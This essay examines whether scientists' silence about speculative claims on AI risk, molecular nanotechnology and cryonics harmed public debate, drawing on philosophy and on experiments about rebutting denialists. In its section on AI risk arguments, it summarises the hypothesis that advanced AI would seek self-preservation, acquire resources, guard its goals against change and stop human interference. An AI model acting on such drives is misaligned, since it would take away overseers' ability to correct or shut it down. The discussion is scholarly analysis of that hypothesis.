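# Expert silence on speculative AI claims and its effect on public debate

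## The three claims and the forms of non-engagement

When a large claim about a future technology sounds like science fiction, the scientists in the closest fields often do not reply, though they have the training to check it. The public then hears mostly from the claim's advocates, along with a few brief dismissals. Arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may have been treated this way between about 2000 and 2020. This may have left the public with worse-judged beliefs and let weak arguments survive among both believers and sceptics. Older disputes over molecular nanotechnology (the proposal to build objects by placing molecules with atomic precision) and cryonics (the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival) offer a comparison.

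Harm of this kind is hard to establish because we can't observe what would have happened had the experts answered. Luke Muehlhauser met this problem in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a study of young fields written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He found that chemists and cryobiologists had engaged in boundary work against the advocates of nanotechnology and cryonics, acting to mark them as outside science, and that both young fields grew slowly. But he allowed that doubts about the technologies' feasibility might entirely explain the slow growth, and he was very unsure that the hostility made much difference.

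He also noticed that the advocates had sought attention from the popular press before they did much technical work, and had spoken dismissively of scientists in neighboring fields. So some of the experts' coldness was a reaction to how the claims had reached the public. If expert silence and poor public debate occur together, the poor debate may have come first.

### What the advocates claimed

The case for AI risk has three parts. The oldest is the intelligence explosion, the conjecture that an AI able to improve AI would set off rapid, compounding gains in ability. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed it in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In the printed version, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better machine. An "explosion" would then follow, and people would hand all the problems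 of science over to machines. The result might be a Utopia or the end of the human race, and Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced close precursors of the idea to John von Neumann in 1949 and to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. Good's better-known paper came out in 1965.

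Later the philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into steps, so that an opponent could see what there was to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
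2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the proviso "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a slower schedule than most advocates proposed. The step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good, who argued that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one better than any that people could design, and that its successor can do the same. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, and Chalmers pointed out that someone might reject this assumption.

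In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The thesis matters because an intelligence explosion would be no great worry if very intelligent machines were bound to want good things. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant machine could care about nothing except counting grains of sand. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely people are to build machines with bad goals, so a critic can dispute the practical forecast without denying the thesis.

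The remaining part is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the first full statement in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless designers explicitly counteracted those tendencies. Bostrom's reasoning was similar. An agent with a goal that lies in the future is more likely to reach it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. But Bostrom's wording was more careful. He expected "many" intelligent agents to behave this way, and he described cases in which an agent would choose to alter its own goals, for example to make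 a promise credible. An objection that refutes Omohundro's claim about "any" design may therefore not refute Bostrom's claim about "many" agents.

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, retell the thought experiment that Bostrom used to connect the parts of the argument. A superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who tries to interfere. AI researchers were the natural judges of this argument, along with the philosophers and cognitive scientists who Chalmers thought should also be interested in it.

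The nanotechnology claim came from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who proposed the molecular assembler, a machine that builds objects by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, liken it to an industrial robot that controls where and when each chemical reaction happens. In a journal paper, *Molecular Engineering* (1981), Drexler described a route to such machines in which people would learn to design proteins, then use them to build machinery that can place reactive groups exactly. He went further in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he claimed that protein machines would build tougher machines, which would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, including more assemblers.

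Drexler based his case on two facts: molecular machines already do basic jobs inside living cells, and engineers can combine parts that do such jobs into complex machines. He also used cells to answer objections, such as the worry that heat would shake these machines too much for them to work. He replied that some cells copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion operations. Chemistry was the right field to judge his argument, and a chemist would most want to examine the step from enzymes, which carry out particular reactions, to a programmable tool that handles nearly all of them. Drexler expected the technology to spread across the world within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest.

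Cryonics is older. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, circulated a preliminary version of *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1962 and published it commercially in 1964. Evan Cooper reached the same idea independently and circulated his own short book late in 1962, according to Biostasis, a cryonics website. *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?* quotes a passage in which Ettinger said the proposal joined one established fact to one reasonable assumption. The fact is that sufficient cold preserves a body indefinitely. The assumption is that medicine will eventually repair almost any damage, including the damage from freezing and whatever caused the death. The jacket of the book's 1965 British edition conceded that the freezing methods of the day did a great deal of harm. Because the proposal depended on future repair, showing that a body thawed today is ruined does not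 refute it. A critic would have to show that the damage destroys something no later medicine could reconstruct.

Cryobiologists, who study what cold does to living tissue, were the obvious people to ask about cryonics. But their expertise covered only part of the question, since nobody is an expert in the medicine of the far future. AI researchers were in much the same position when asked about machines far more advanced than the ones they knew.

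The three cases are not wholly separate. *Engines of Creation* also predicted machine intelligence and the rebuilding of human bodies, and Ettinger's assumption needed machines that could rebuild tissue molecule by molecule. Someone who had dismissed one of these ideas was more likely to dismiss the others, so the cases provide fewer than three independent tests.

### Five ways an expert can respond

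Faced with any of these claims, an expert who is not persuaded can do one of five things.

- Say nothing. Chalmers reports that Good was an eminent academic and that his 1965 article still went largely unappreciated at the time.
- Dismiss the claim in a line. The cryobiologist Arthur Rowe compared belief in revival to believing "you can turn hamburger back into a cow", a remark preserved in Cryonics Archive's *Notable Quotes*.
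- Shut the advocates out. A by-law that the Society for Cryobiology adopted in 1982, and which Darwin (1991), in *Cold War*, reprinted, let its governors refuse or expel people who promoted practices they judged unscientific.
- Attack a straw man, a weaker version of the claim than the one its advocates hold. The medical blog Respectful Insolence's *The fantasy of cryonics in an unexpected place* (2014) objected that whatever killed the frozen person would still be there after revival, although Ettinger's assumption had covered the cause of death from the start.
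- Publish a detailed rebuttal, which states the claim as its advocates state it and explains which step fails and why. A detailed rebuttal of Good might grant him his first machine and then show that each further improvement takes more effort than the last, so that the gains tail off.

Non-engagement means that an expert does not answer the best-stated version of a claim with reasons. It includes silence, brief dismissal, exclusion and straw man arguments. A detailed rebuttal counts as engagement, and so does agreement if the expert gives reasons.

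Calling a remark a dismissal does not imply that the expert was right or wrong. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who both predicted superhuman machines, at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues, who work on AI risk themselves, call his scepticism perfectly reasonable, because those ideas then had no formal framework or observations behind them. (Rees later co-edited the book in which their chapter appears.) His remark still counts as a brief dismissal because it does not explain where Good's reasoning fails.

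Some responses fall between engagement and non-engagement. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and wrote about it on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009). Pigliucci set out the premises fairly and complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. He gave a reason for objecting to the actual argument, but he criticized its vocabulary without saying which step is false. Chalmers's article, published the next year, defines all three terms. Nothing shows that the complaint prompted the definitions, though one would hope for this sort of improvement from engagement.

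### Splitting the charge

The charge against the experts is that they did not engage, that the public's beliefs were worse as a result, and that weak arguments lasted longer on both sides. Any of these three claims could be false even if the other two were true.

We can mostly check whether experts engaged by searching the journals and meetings of the neighbouring field. Finding hardly any answers to the claim in its advocates' own terms over many years would support the charge, while finding a number of them, early enough to matter, would weaken it. For AI, there is already some evidence on both sides. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that discussion had largely taken place outside universities, but he listed exceptions, including two symposia that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised in 1999 and 2000. Chalmers's article then drew 26 contributions to a journal symposium, and in *The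 Singularity: A Reply* he thanked those who had engaged with it in detail.

An expert cannot rebut the best version of a claim before anyone has stated it. Omohundro's paper appeared in 2007 and Bostrom's in 2012, so an AI researcher who ignored instrumental convergence in 2001 had much less to answer than one who ignored it in 2013. Chemists had a detailed technical argument to answer sooner, in Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

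The usual standard for judging whether the public's beliefs were worse is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy of them happen. Calibration can't be measured from a single open question, such as whether anyone will ever revive a frozen body. It has to be measured across many forecasts whose dates have passed, or estimated by comparing the public's confidence with that of specialists, which works only as far as the specialists are right.

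The public may also come to believe a false claim because nobody answers its advocates, or reject a true one because a famous scientist jokes about it. The charge would be stronger if experiments showed that people who read a detailed rebuttal end up nearer the truth than people who get silence or a joke, and if polls showed the same pattern outside the laboratory. It would be weaker if rebuttals changed few minds, or if the public's views had tracked the specialists' all along. The public may also have paid little attention to either side. By Open Philanthropy's count, companies had preserved only about 250 people between the 1960s and 2017. This suggests that unopposed advocates did not persuade much of the public, although the price, which Respectful Insolence puts at about $28,000 for one provider, would have kept the number down in any case.

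An argument is weak, in the sense used here, if one of its steps fails or relies on a term with no clear meaning, and a competent critic could have shown this with the knowledge of the time. Its conclusion may still be true. If the charge is right, such arguments should circulate for years while experts stay away, and fade once somebody answers them in detail. A small example comes from the sceptics' side. According to Cryonics Archive, a source friendly to cryonics, the science writer Michael Shermer made a dismissive remark about frozen brains, the cryonics company Alcor objected at length, and Shermer later acknowledged that the remark may not have been appropriate.

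Advocates sometimes drop a weak argument without visible pressure from experts, which counts against the charge. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded an institute devoted to safe AI, extrapolated the growth of computing speed to predict a singularity by 2021. Chalmers notes that by 2010 the article was labeled "obsolete" and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the argument. Drexler also revised his ideas. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler 2006), he says further study persuaded him that tiny self-replicating machines were unnecessary, and he described a simpler desktop system in *Nanosystems*. The replicating machines still appeared in films and video games, so an argument can improve in the technical literature while the version most people know stays the same.

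## Why experts stay silent and what silence tells a listener

An expert who leaves a speculative claim unanswered may think it false, think it possible, or never have looked at it. A listener usually can't tell which, and some reasons for silence depend much more than others on the claim's merits.

### Reasons for declining

The most obvious reason experts stay silent is that objecting takes time. To rebut Drexler's assembler, a chemist has to read a long argument, find the step that fails and explain the failure to people who aren't chemists, while repeating the original claim takes minutes. In *Silence and Objecting* (Lackey 2018), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey lists being busy or tired among the causes of silence, and adds that people save their objections for the disputes they care about most. In a companion paper, *The Duty to Object* (Lackey 2018), she calls effective objections a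 limited good. People start to tune out a habitual complainer, so 35 objections from one colleague carry less weight than one each from 35 colleagues.

Replying also does little for a career, because journals and hiring committees mostly reward new results, and correcting an error in a popular book seldom produces a new result in chemistry. Junior researchers, who have more to fear than professors with permanent posts, may worry that colleagues will find it odd that they took the book seriously.

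Many scientists also hold that whoever makes a surprising claim must prove it, and that nobody owes them a reply until they do. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, but the philosopher Huw Price thinks it is a bad one for deciding which dangers to investigate. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before experts should take it seriously. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering narratives".

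Price used examples from engineering to show how sure a dismissive expert would need to be. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle, while the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* explosion put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offered that rate as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species.

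His rule concerns how much attention a claim deserves, not how probable it is. It needs some limit, since people can invent disasters faster than experts can examine them. It also applies unevenly to the three cases, because wrongly dismissing AI risk may endanger everybody, while wrongly dismissing cryonics harms mainly the people who would otherwise have signed up.

A busy expert may also assume that a colleague closer to the subject has already written an answer. Sometimes that is true, but few people check, and if every qualified person assumes it, nobody writes one. One way to find out whether an answer exists is to ask critics for the one they have in mind, as the programmer Paul Crowley did in an appeal to critics of cryonics.

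Experts who lack the time to respond, or get no reward for it, stay silent about sound and unsound claims alike, so a listener cannot tell from their silence whether a claim is sound.

### Whether an invitation outlasts a rebuttal

Some experts stay silent on purpose, because they fear that a reply would make the claim look respectable. The philosopher Neil Levy has given the most careful defence of this policy. Levy (2019), in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, relies on the idea of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how credible a claim or speaker is, as opposed to evidence about the subject itself. If a drunk man finds the case for booking a flight to Las Vegas convincing, his drunkenness is higher-order evidence that he shouldn't trust his judgement. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

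1. An invitation to speak at a university picks one person out of a crowd of possible speakers, so listeners reasonably take it as evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere.
2. A rebuttal deals with what the speaker said about the subject. It does nothing to the fact that the university chose this speaker.
3. So if the speaker's view is false, the invitation creates misleading evidence that no amount of argument can remove.

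People who speak from a soapbox at Hyde Park have selected themselves, so they don't gain the credibility that an invitation gives a speaker. An invitation is weaker evidence if listeners learn that the speaker got it for another reason, such as giving the university a large donation or being the dean's cousin.

Even if all this is right, the audience may not leave more inclined to believe the speaker. Take a listener who gives a claim odds of 1 to 9, which is a 10 percent chance. Suppose the invitation doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or 18 percent, and a strong rebuttal then divides them by ten, which lowers the chance to about 2 percent. The invitation still helped the speaker, since the rebuttal alone would have lowered the chance to about 1 percent, but the listener is far more sceptical than before the event. Had the rebuttal cut the odds by only a fifth, the listener would have ended at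 15 percent, and the hosts would have done better not to invite the speaker. Levy's argument establishes that both effects exist, but not how large they are. Experimenters can measure them by letting an audience hear the same speaker with and without an expert who answers.

Refusing to engage with a speaker can also help that speaker. In the comments under the article, a reader argued to Levy that people whom universities turn away often present themselves as dissident truth-tellers. Levy accepted that a refusal can also serve as higher-order evidence, but replied that creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists just to be able to say that the debates took place. He called the balance between these effects partly an empirical question and said the answer might differ by issue.

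The argument is weaker for speculative technology than for Levy's examples. *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (Levy 2019), the journal version, limits its conclusion to cases where the higher-order evidence would mislead, so the host has to know that the speaker is wrong. Scientists know that creationists are wrong, but an AI researcher who had never examined Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not know that it was wrong.

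That argument is also about giving someone a platform, but a chemist can publish an answer to Drexler without inviting him to speak. The answer might suggest to the public that his book deserved a chemist's attention, but a book from a commercial publisher already has some of that credibility, and the chemist's silence doesn't remove it.

### Choosing between experts who never meet

Most listeners can't judge the chemistry, so they have to judge the chemists. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two people who both claim expertise and who disagree. The philosopher listed five kinds of evidence:

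- the arguments each one gives, including criticisms of the other
- how many other experts agree with each
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Non-engagement does the most damage to the evidence from arguments. Novices can seldom check an expert's premises directly. They can, however, watch how a debate goes. If one expert has an answer to every point and the other never manages to answer anything, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason, though not a conclusive one, to credit the first speaker with more expertise. (Speed and polish are poorer signs, because people can practise them.)

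An advocate whom experts ignore can look superior to them because the advocate has answered all the stock objections and nobody has responded to those answers. But the lack of a response is a sign of superiority only if the experts are trying to respond. If a chemist has never opened *Engines of Creation*, the chemist's silence about the book doesn't mean that its critics have lost the argument.

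Counting experts becomes harder too, since the listener hears only from the few who have spoken, and those few may not count separately. Goldman used probability theory to show when a second opinion adds anything. Let X and Y be two experts and H the claim in dispute. Once a novice knows that X believes H, learning that Y also believes it should raise the novice's confidence only if

When one person believes a claim, a second person is more likely to believe it too if the claim is true than if it is false.

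If one person would agree with another just as readily when the other is wrong, that agreement adds no evidence. A guru and a thousand obedient followers therefore count as one opinion. So do fifty enthusiasts who all took the argument from one book, and five scientists who all dismiss cryonics because they heard the same joke. A detailed rebuttal is better evidence, because an expert who has worked through the advocates' reasons and can point to the step that fails has probably not just copied a colleague's opinion.

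Credentials and interests are visible whether or not anyone replies, so listeners rely on them more than they should. A chair in chemistry shows that someone has mastered chemistry, but not that they have thought about assemblers. On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. A company that sells cryopreservation has an obvious financial stake, but Goldman notes that whole fields can also be biased because they compete with neighbouring fields for money and recognition. People can argue about motives for years without learning whether the technology would work.

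Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will know and can credit whoever predicted it. Advocates of speculative technologies have made some forecasts that can be checked in this way, including Drexler's outer date of 2036 and Yudkowsky's singularity by 2021. Experts who stay silent make no forecasts to check, so the advocates' mistakes are on record but nobody can tell whether the experts would have done better.

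### "I would have heard about it by now"

A listener with no debate to follow may treat the silence as evidence. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of inference in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg recalled a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen a great deal in two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but news outlets had given it little coverage. The same reasoning would be sound for a claim that the Eiffel Tower had collapsed, because everyone would hear about that.

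*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* sets out five conditions that Goldberg thinks such an inference must meet to give knowledge. There must be a source that would report the matter, and it must cover such matters reliably. It must have had enough time to find out and publish. The listener must have come across no report, and must be someone a report would have reached. The paper gives the example of a white factory worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s who hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. He rejects the story because he has not seen it in the *Detroit Free Press*. The story is true, and his inference fails because the newspaper doesn't reliably cover such things.

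Speculative technology does badly on several of these conditions. Nobody has the job of checking whether a molecular assembler is possible, the way regulators check whether a new aircraft is safe. An answer in a specialist journal may never reach people who read the claim in a paperback. And a few years may not be enough time for a response if the relevant experts have not yet heard of the claim.

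Listeners can also draw opposite conclusions from the same silence. A sceptic may reason that if advanced AI were dangerous, computer scientists would be saying so. A believer may reason that if the argument for that danger were flawed, some computer scientist would have pointed out the flaw by now. Both assume that computer scientists usually comment on such claims.

### How far silence should move a listener

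Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much depends on that assumption. If 100 of 1,000 speculative claims are sound, a listener who has not yet heard from experts should give each claim a 10 percent chance of being sound, called the prior. This example assumes for now that no sound claim ever receives a detailed rebuttal.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are sound, and experts rebut only unsound ones. If they rebut 80 percent of the 900 unsound claims, 180 unsound claims and the 100 sound ones go unanswered. An unanswered claim therefore has about a 36 percent chance of being sound, compared with 10 percent for all claims. If experts rebut only 10 percent of the unsound claims, 910 claims go unanswered and the chance is about 11 percent, so a listener learns almost nothing from their silence.

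In general, with a prior p and a rebuttal rate r for unsound claims, the chance that an unanswered claim is sound is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

The danger is getting r wrong. A listener who thinks experts rebut 80 percent of bad claims, when they really rebut 10 percent, will assign a 36 percent probability to unrebutted claims that are sound only 11 percent of the time. This listener is miscalibrated because they misjudged how experts behave, not because they misjudged the technology. A listener who makes the opposite error will assign 11 percent when 36 percent would be right.

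How much a listener can infer from silence depends on how often rebuttals reach the listener. If experts rebut 80 percent of unsound claims but only one rebuttal in eight gets beyond the specialist journals, the public hears rebuttals of only 10 percent of those claims. Even a listener who knows how conscientious the experts are may therefore read far too much into hearing no rebuttal.

Experts sometimes rebut sound claims by mistake. If 10 percent of claims are sound, and experts rebut 40 percent of the sound ones and 80 percent of the unsound ones, then an unanswered claim has a 25 percent chance of being sound and a rebutted claim has about a 5 percent chance.

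Experts may also endorse claims, and this can reverse the effect of silence. Suppose they endorse 80 percent of sound claims and rebut 10 percent of unsound ones. They then stay silent on 20 sound claims and 810 unsound ones, so a claim that no expert discusses has only a 2.4 percent chance of being sound. A sceptic who expects to hear about real dangers is assuming something like this. Depending on the experts' habits, a claim met with silence can have a 36, 11 or 2 percent chance of being sound, so silence misleads listeners who misjudge how often experts respond.

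The same reasoning applies to one-line dismissals. If scientists joke about strange-sounding claims whether or not the claims are sound, a joke should not change how likely a listener thinks a claim is to be true.

### Whether experts owe a reply

Perhaps experts ought to reply more often. Lackey argues that people have a duty to object to what they take to be false or unwarranted, partly for moral reasons and partly to protect other people's true beliefs. In her sense, an objection only has to put the dissent on record, even if it is unlikely to persuade anyone.

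The duty to object is weaker when other people have already objected and stronger when nobody has. It also grows with a person's standing, so a pediatrician may have a duty to speak publicly about vaccine safety that an ordinary citizen doesn't. The duty therefore seems strong in a field full of respected scientists where nobody has answered a popular claim.

But the duty leaves room for choice, much like the duty to give to charity, because a person who had to correct every falsehood would have no time for anything else. Lackey thinks it becomes strict only in situations like a rescue. Her example is a cancer researcher at a conference who hears a colleague speak hopefully of a treatment that the researcher has found, over three years of work, to be useless and often harmful. The researcher has to speak up immediately. Experts rarely face that kind of urgency when they hear a speculative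 claim about the far future.

Lackey places the duty on groups as well as individuals, which addresses the case of experts who assume that someone else has answered. She rejects the philosopher Liam Murphy's proposal that nobody has to do more than a fair share when others do nothing. If two people pass two drowning children and one person does nothing, the other can't save one child and walk away. By the same reasoning, a chemist's excuse that other chemists could have replied to Drexler holds only if one of them did.

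In Lackey's examples, the objectors already know that the statement is false or groundless, but an expert who has never studied the claim doesn't know that. A duty to object would first require a duty to look into the claim, which is much more demanding. And where expertise covers only part of the question, as it does for cryobiologists, the duty can't extend beyond that part.

### Silence among colleagues

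Experts have to interpret one another's silence too. Goldberg has argued that people in a conversation are entitled to assume that a silent hearer accepts what the speaker has just asserted, unless they have reason to think otherwise. Lackey replies that this assumption is unsafe because people keep quiet for many reasons, most of which others can't see. Lackey's account seems to fit silence about fringe claims better, since lack of time and fear for one's reputation could explain much of that silence. But people often read silence as agreement, whether or not they are entitled to.

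Silence can produce pluralistic ignorance, a state in which many people privately doubt a view but wrongly think that most others hold it. The view here would be that a claim such as the intelligence explosion is not worth serious discussion. In a field of 100 researchers, for example, five might mock the claim in public while 95 say nothing. Suppose that sixty of the silent ones privately think the claim deserves a hearing. Each of them hears only the mockery and concludes that nearly everyone agrees with it. They expect to lose respect if they speak up, so all sixty stay quiet, and the rest take their silence as agreement. Newcomers then learn the apparent consensus and repeat it, and all of this can happen without anyone lying or arguing badly.

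Silence alone doesn't prove that this has happened. If 90 of the 100 really do think the claim is nonsense, the field looks the same from outside, and everyone's impression of it is correct. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to ask researchers in private what they think and what they believe their colleagues think. The mechanism can also work among advocates. Members of a small movement may each doubt a step in the argument but say nothing because the others seem so sure.

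### Predictions

The charge against the experts already implies that detailed rebuttals should be scarce and that weak arguments should persist when experts stay silent. If this account of silence is right, the evidence should also show some more specific patterns.

- In experiments, people who hear an advocate with no reply should move toward the advocate. If Levy's worry is serious in practice, an expert who turns up and answers should sometimes leave the audience more favourable to the claim than an expert who stays away.
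- Experts who explain their silence should mention time, reputation or the risk of lending credibility more often than a flaw they have found.
- If pluralistic ignorance was at work, experts' private opinions should be less dismissive than their public remarks, and experts should overestimate how dismissive their colleagues are.
- Public opinion could err in either direction. Listeners who expect experts to expose bad claims should be too confident in the unanswered ones, and listeners who expect experts to announce real dangers should be too doubtful. A gap between the public and the specialists would show which habit was more common, provided the public had heard of the claim at all.

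## Experiments on answering and not answering

Psychologists have tested whether an expert's reply limits an advocate's influence on an audience, but mostly in debates about vaccines, where they already know who is right.

### A vaccine debate with and without an expert

*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six online experiments with 1,773 participants. In five of them, people learned about an invented disease called dysomeria and a recommended vaccine against it. They then heard or read a radio discussion with a science denier, someone who rejects well-established findings. He argued that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that isn't completely safe, and that the health authorities can't be trusted. The other experiment used a climate change denier.

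The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four versions of the discussion:

- No advocate for science appeared.
- An advocate replied with facts, such as the vaccine's safety record.
- An advocate exposed the denier's rhetorical technique, for example by explaining that no medical product, not even aspirin, is 100 percent safe.
- An advocate did both.

Before and after the discussion, participants rated their attitude to vaccination (or to climate action) and their intention to act. Because the scales differed between experiments, Schmid and Betsch combined the results using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

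g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation pooled across the groups, and N is the number of people. The first bracket corrects for a slight overestimate of the effect in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Attitude (g) | Intention (g) |
|---|---|---|
| After the debate, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
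| Any reply, compared with no advocate | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Factual reply, compared with versions lacking one | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Technique reply, compared with versions lacking one | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Both replies, compared with only one | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The debate did the most harm when nobody answered the denier. If the changes follow a bell curve, a g of 0.57 means the debate harmed the average person who heard a reply less than it harmed about 72 percent of those who heard none. Combining the two replies had no clear added benefit, since the confidence intervals in the last row include zero.

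The separate figures for the two kinds of reply look small next to the figure for any reply because the comparison groups differ. Half the people who heard no factual reply heard a technique reply instead, so they already had some protection. In the largest experiment, with 921 Americans, the factual reply helped on its own but made no detectable difference when the advocate also exposed the technique.

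The climate experiment only partly fits this pattern. The denier made participants' attitudes to climate action more negative but had no detectable effect on their intention to act (F = 0.03, p = 0.854), so there was no detectable drop in intention for a reply to reverse. In *How to Debate a Science Denier* (Scientific American, 2019), Betsch said the participants were German students, who rarely meet climate denial and were hard to sway. That may be right, but their average intention beforehand was only 58 on a 100-point scale, so it had plenty of room to fall.

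Even with an advocate present, the audience usually ended up less favourable to vaccination than it had been at the start. Schmid and Betsch therefore thought an expert should refuse to take part if the refusal would get the debate cancelled. The denier spoke in every version of their experiments, so the experiments measured what an expert adds to a debate that will happen anyway. Answering Levy's question about whether to invite the speaker at all also requires a comparison with an audience that never hears the denier.

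### Experts who attend but don't answer

A follow-up study separated the effect of an expert's presence from the effect of an expert's reply. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people, mostly students, a mock television discussion about the dysomeria vaccine. They were studying false balance, which means giving two sides equal room when the evidence strongly favours one. A weight-of-evidence format is meant to show the audience where most of the evidence lies.

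In some versions three advocates faced three deniers, and in others five advocates faced one. The advocates either responded or stayed silent. In the second and third experiments, some participants first read a general explanation of false balance, which gave no indication of whether the coming discussion was falsely balanced.

Outnumbering the denier did not help overall. In the first experiment there was a hint that five advocates did better than three if one of them replied, but the two larger experiments did not confirm it, even when all the advocates spoke. The advocates all worked for the same agency, so viewers may have counted them as one source. (The researchers doubted this explanation, because other work had found that people are swayed by several sources even when all of them rely on the same original.)

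The warning protected people's intention to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine in both experiments, but protected their general attitude in only one. Replies had a larger effect. On the measures where both helped, replies accounted for two to seven times as much of the variation in how people changed, after setting the other factors aside. Viewers who see experts stay silent apparently either do not work out what those experts think or give it little weight.

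*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four experiments on whether experts have to be polite. The 3,226 American participants read social media exchanges about the same vaccine or about genetically modified food, and some of the replies included swearing, insults and words in capital letters. In the third experiment, people's intention to vaccinate was 0.37 standard deviations higher after a polite reply than after no reply, and 0.31 higher after a hostile one. Hostile speakers seemed less competent, but their replies still mostly worked. An unanswered denier also lowered people's attitudes and intentions when the topic was genetically modified food.

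This does not show that ridicule works, because the hostile replies contained the same counterarguments as the polite ones. None of the experiments tested a one-line dismissal like Rowe's remark about hamburger and cows, which contained no argument. They show that replying with reasons is better than saying nothing, but not how a joke would compare with either. Schmid was an author of all three studies, and most of the experiments used the same invented disease and much the same script, so they are not fully independent of one another.

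### Backfire and amplification

Many scientists have avoided debates because they feared a backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. Earlier studies had reported this effect among people who distrusted vaccines and among American conservatives who read about climate change. Schmid and Betsch looked for it in similar groups and found that replies helped American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines the most. These were also the groups in which the denier did the most damage. Conservatives who heard a single kind of reply ended up about 14 points higher on the 100-point scales than those who heard none, compared with 5 to 7 points for liberals. The researchers treated these subgroup results as only suggestive. Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that his field had perhaps been "overselling the backfire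 effect".

Other research on debunking (correcting a false claim after people have heard it) mostly agrees. The American Psychological Association reviewed this work in a consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), and concluded that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. But their effect fades as people forget them, and people who have been corrected usually still believe the falsehood more than people who never heard it. Corrections also often fail to reach the people who most need them, because those who believe the false claim avoid them.

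A correction can persuade people that an argument is wrong without changing their conclusion. *Effects of debunking interventions on endorsement of alternative medicine* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in Peru that tested corrections about the "egg cleanse", a popular alternative treatment. Participants became less likely to endorse the reasons people give for using it, but their belief that it works and their willingness to use it were harder to change. Experts who refute weak arguments for a technology may likewise improve the arguments people make while having little effect on how many people believe in it.

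Amplification is a different danger from backfire. The reply works on people who have already heard the claim, but also spreads it to people who hadn't. According to *It won't end with COVID* (2025), an article on antivaccine activism, United States health agencies did not routinely correct prominent vaccine falsehoods because they feared amplifying them. The article treats this reasoning as understandable but considers it essential to correct falsehoods as they appear. A review from the same year, *Effective communication and public engagement strategies to counter misinformation about infectious diseases*, was more cautious, warning that drawing attention to myths can raise people's concerns and make them less willing to vaccinate.

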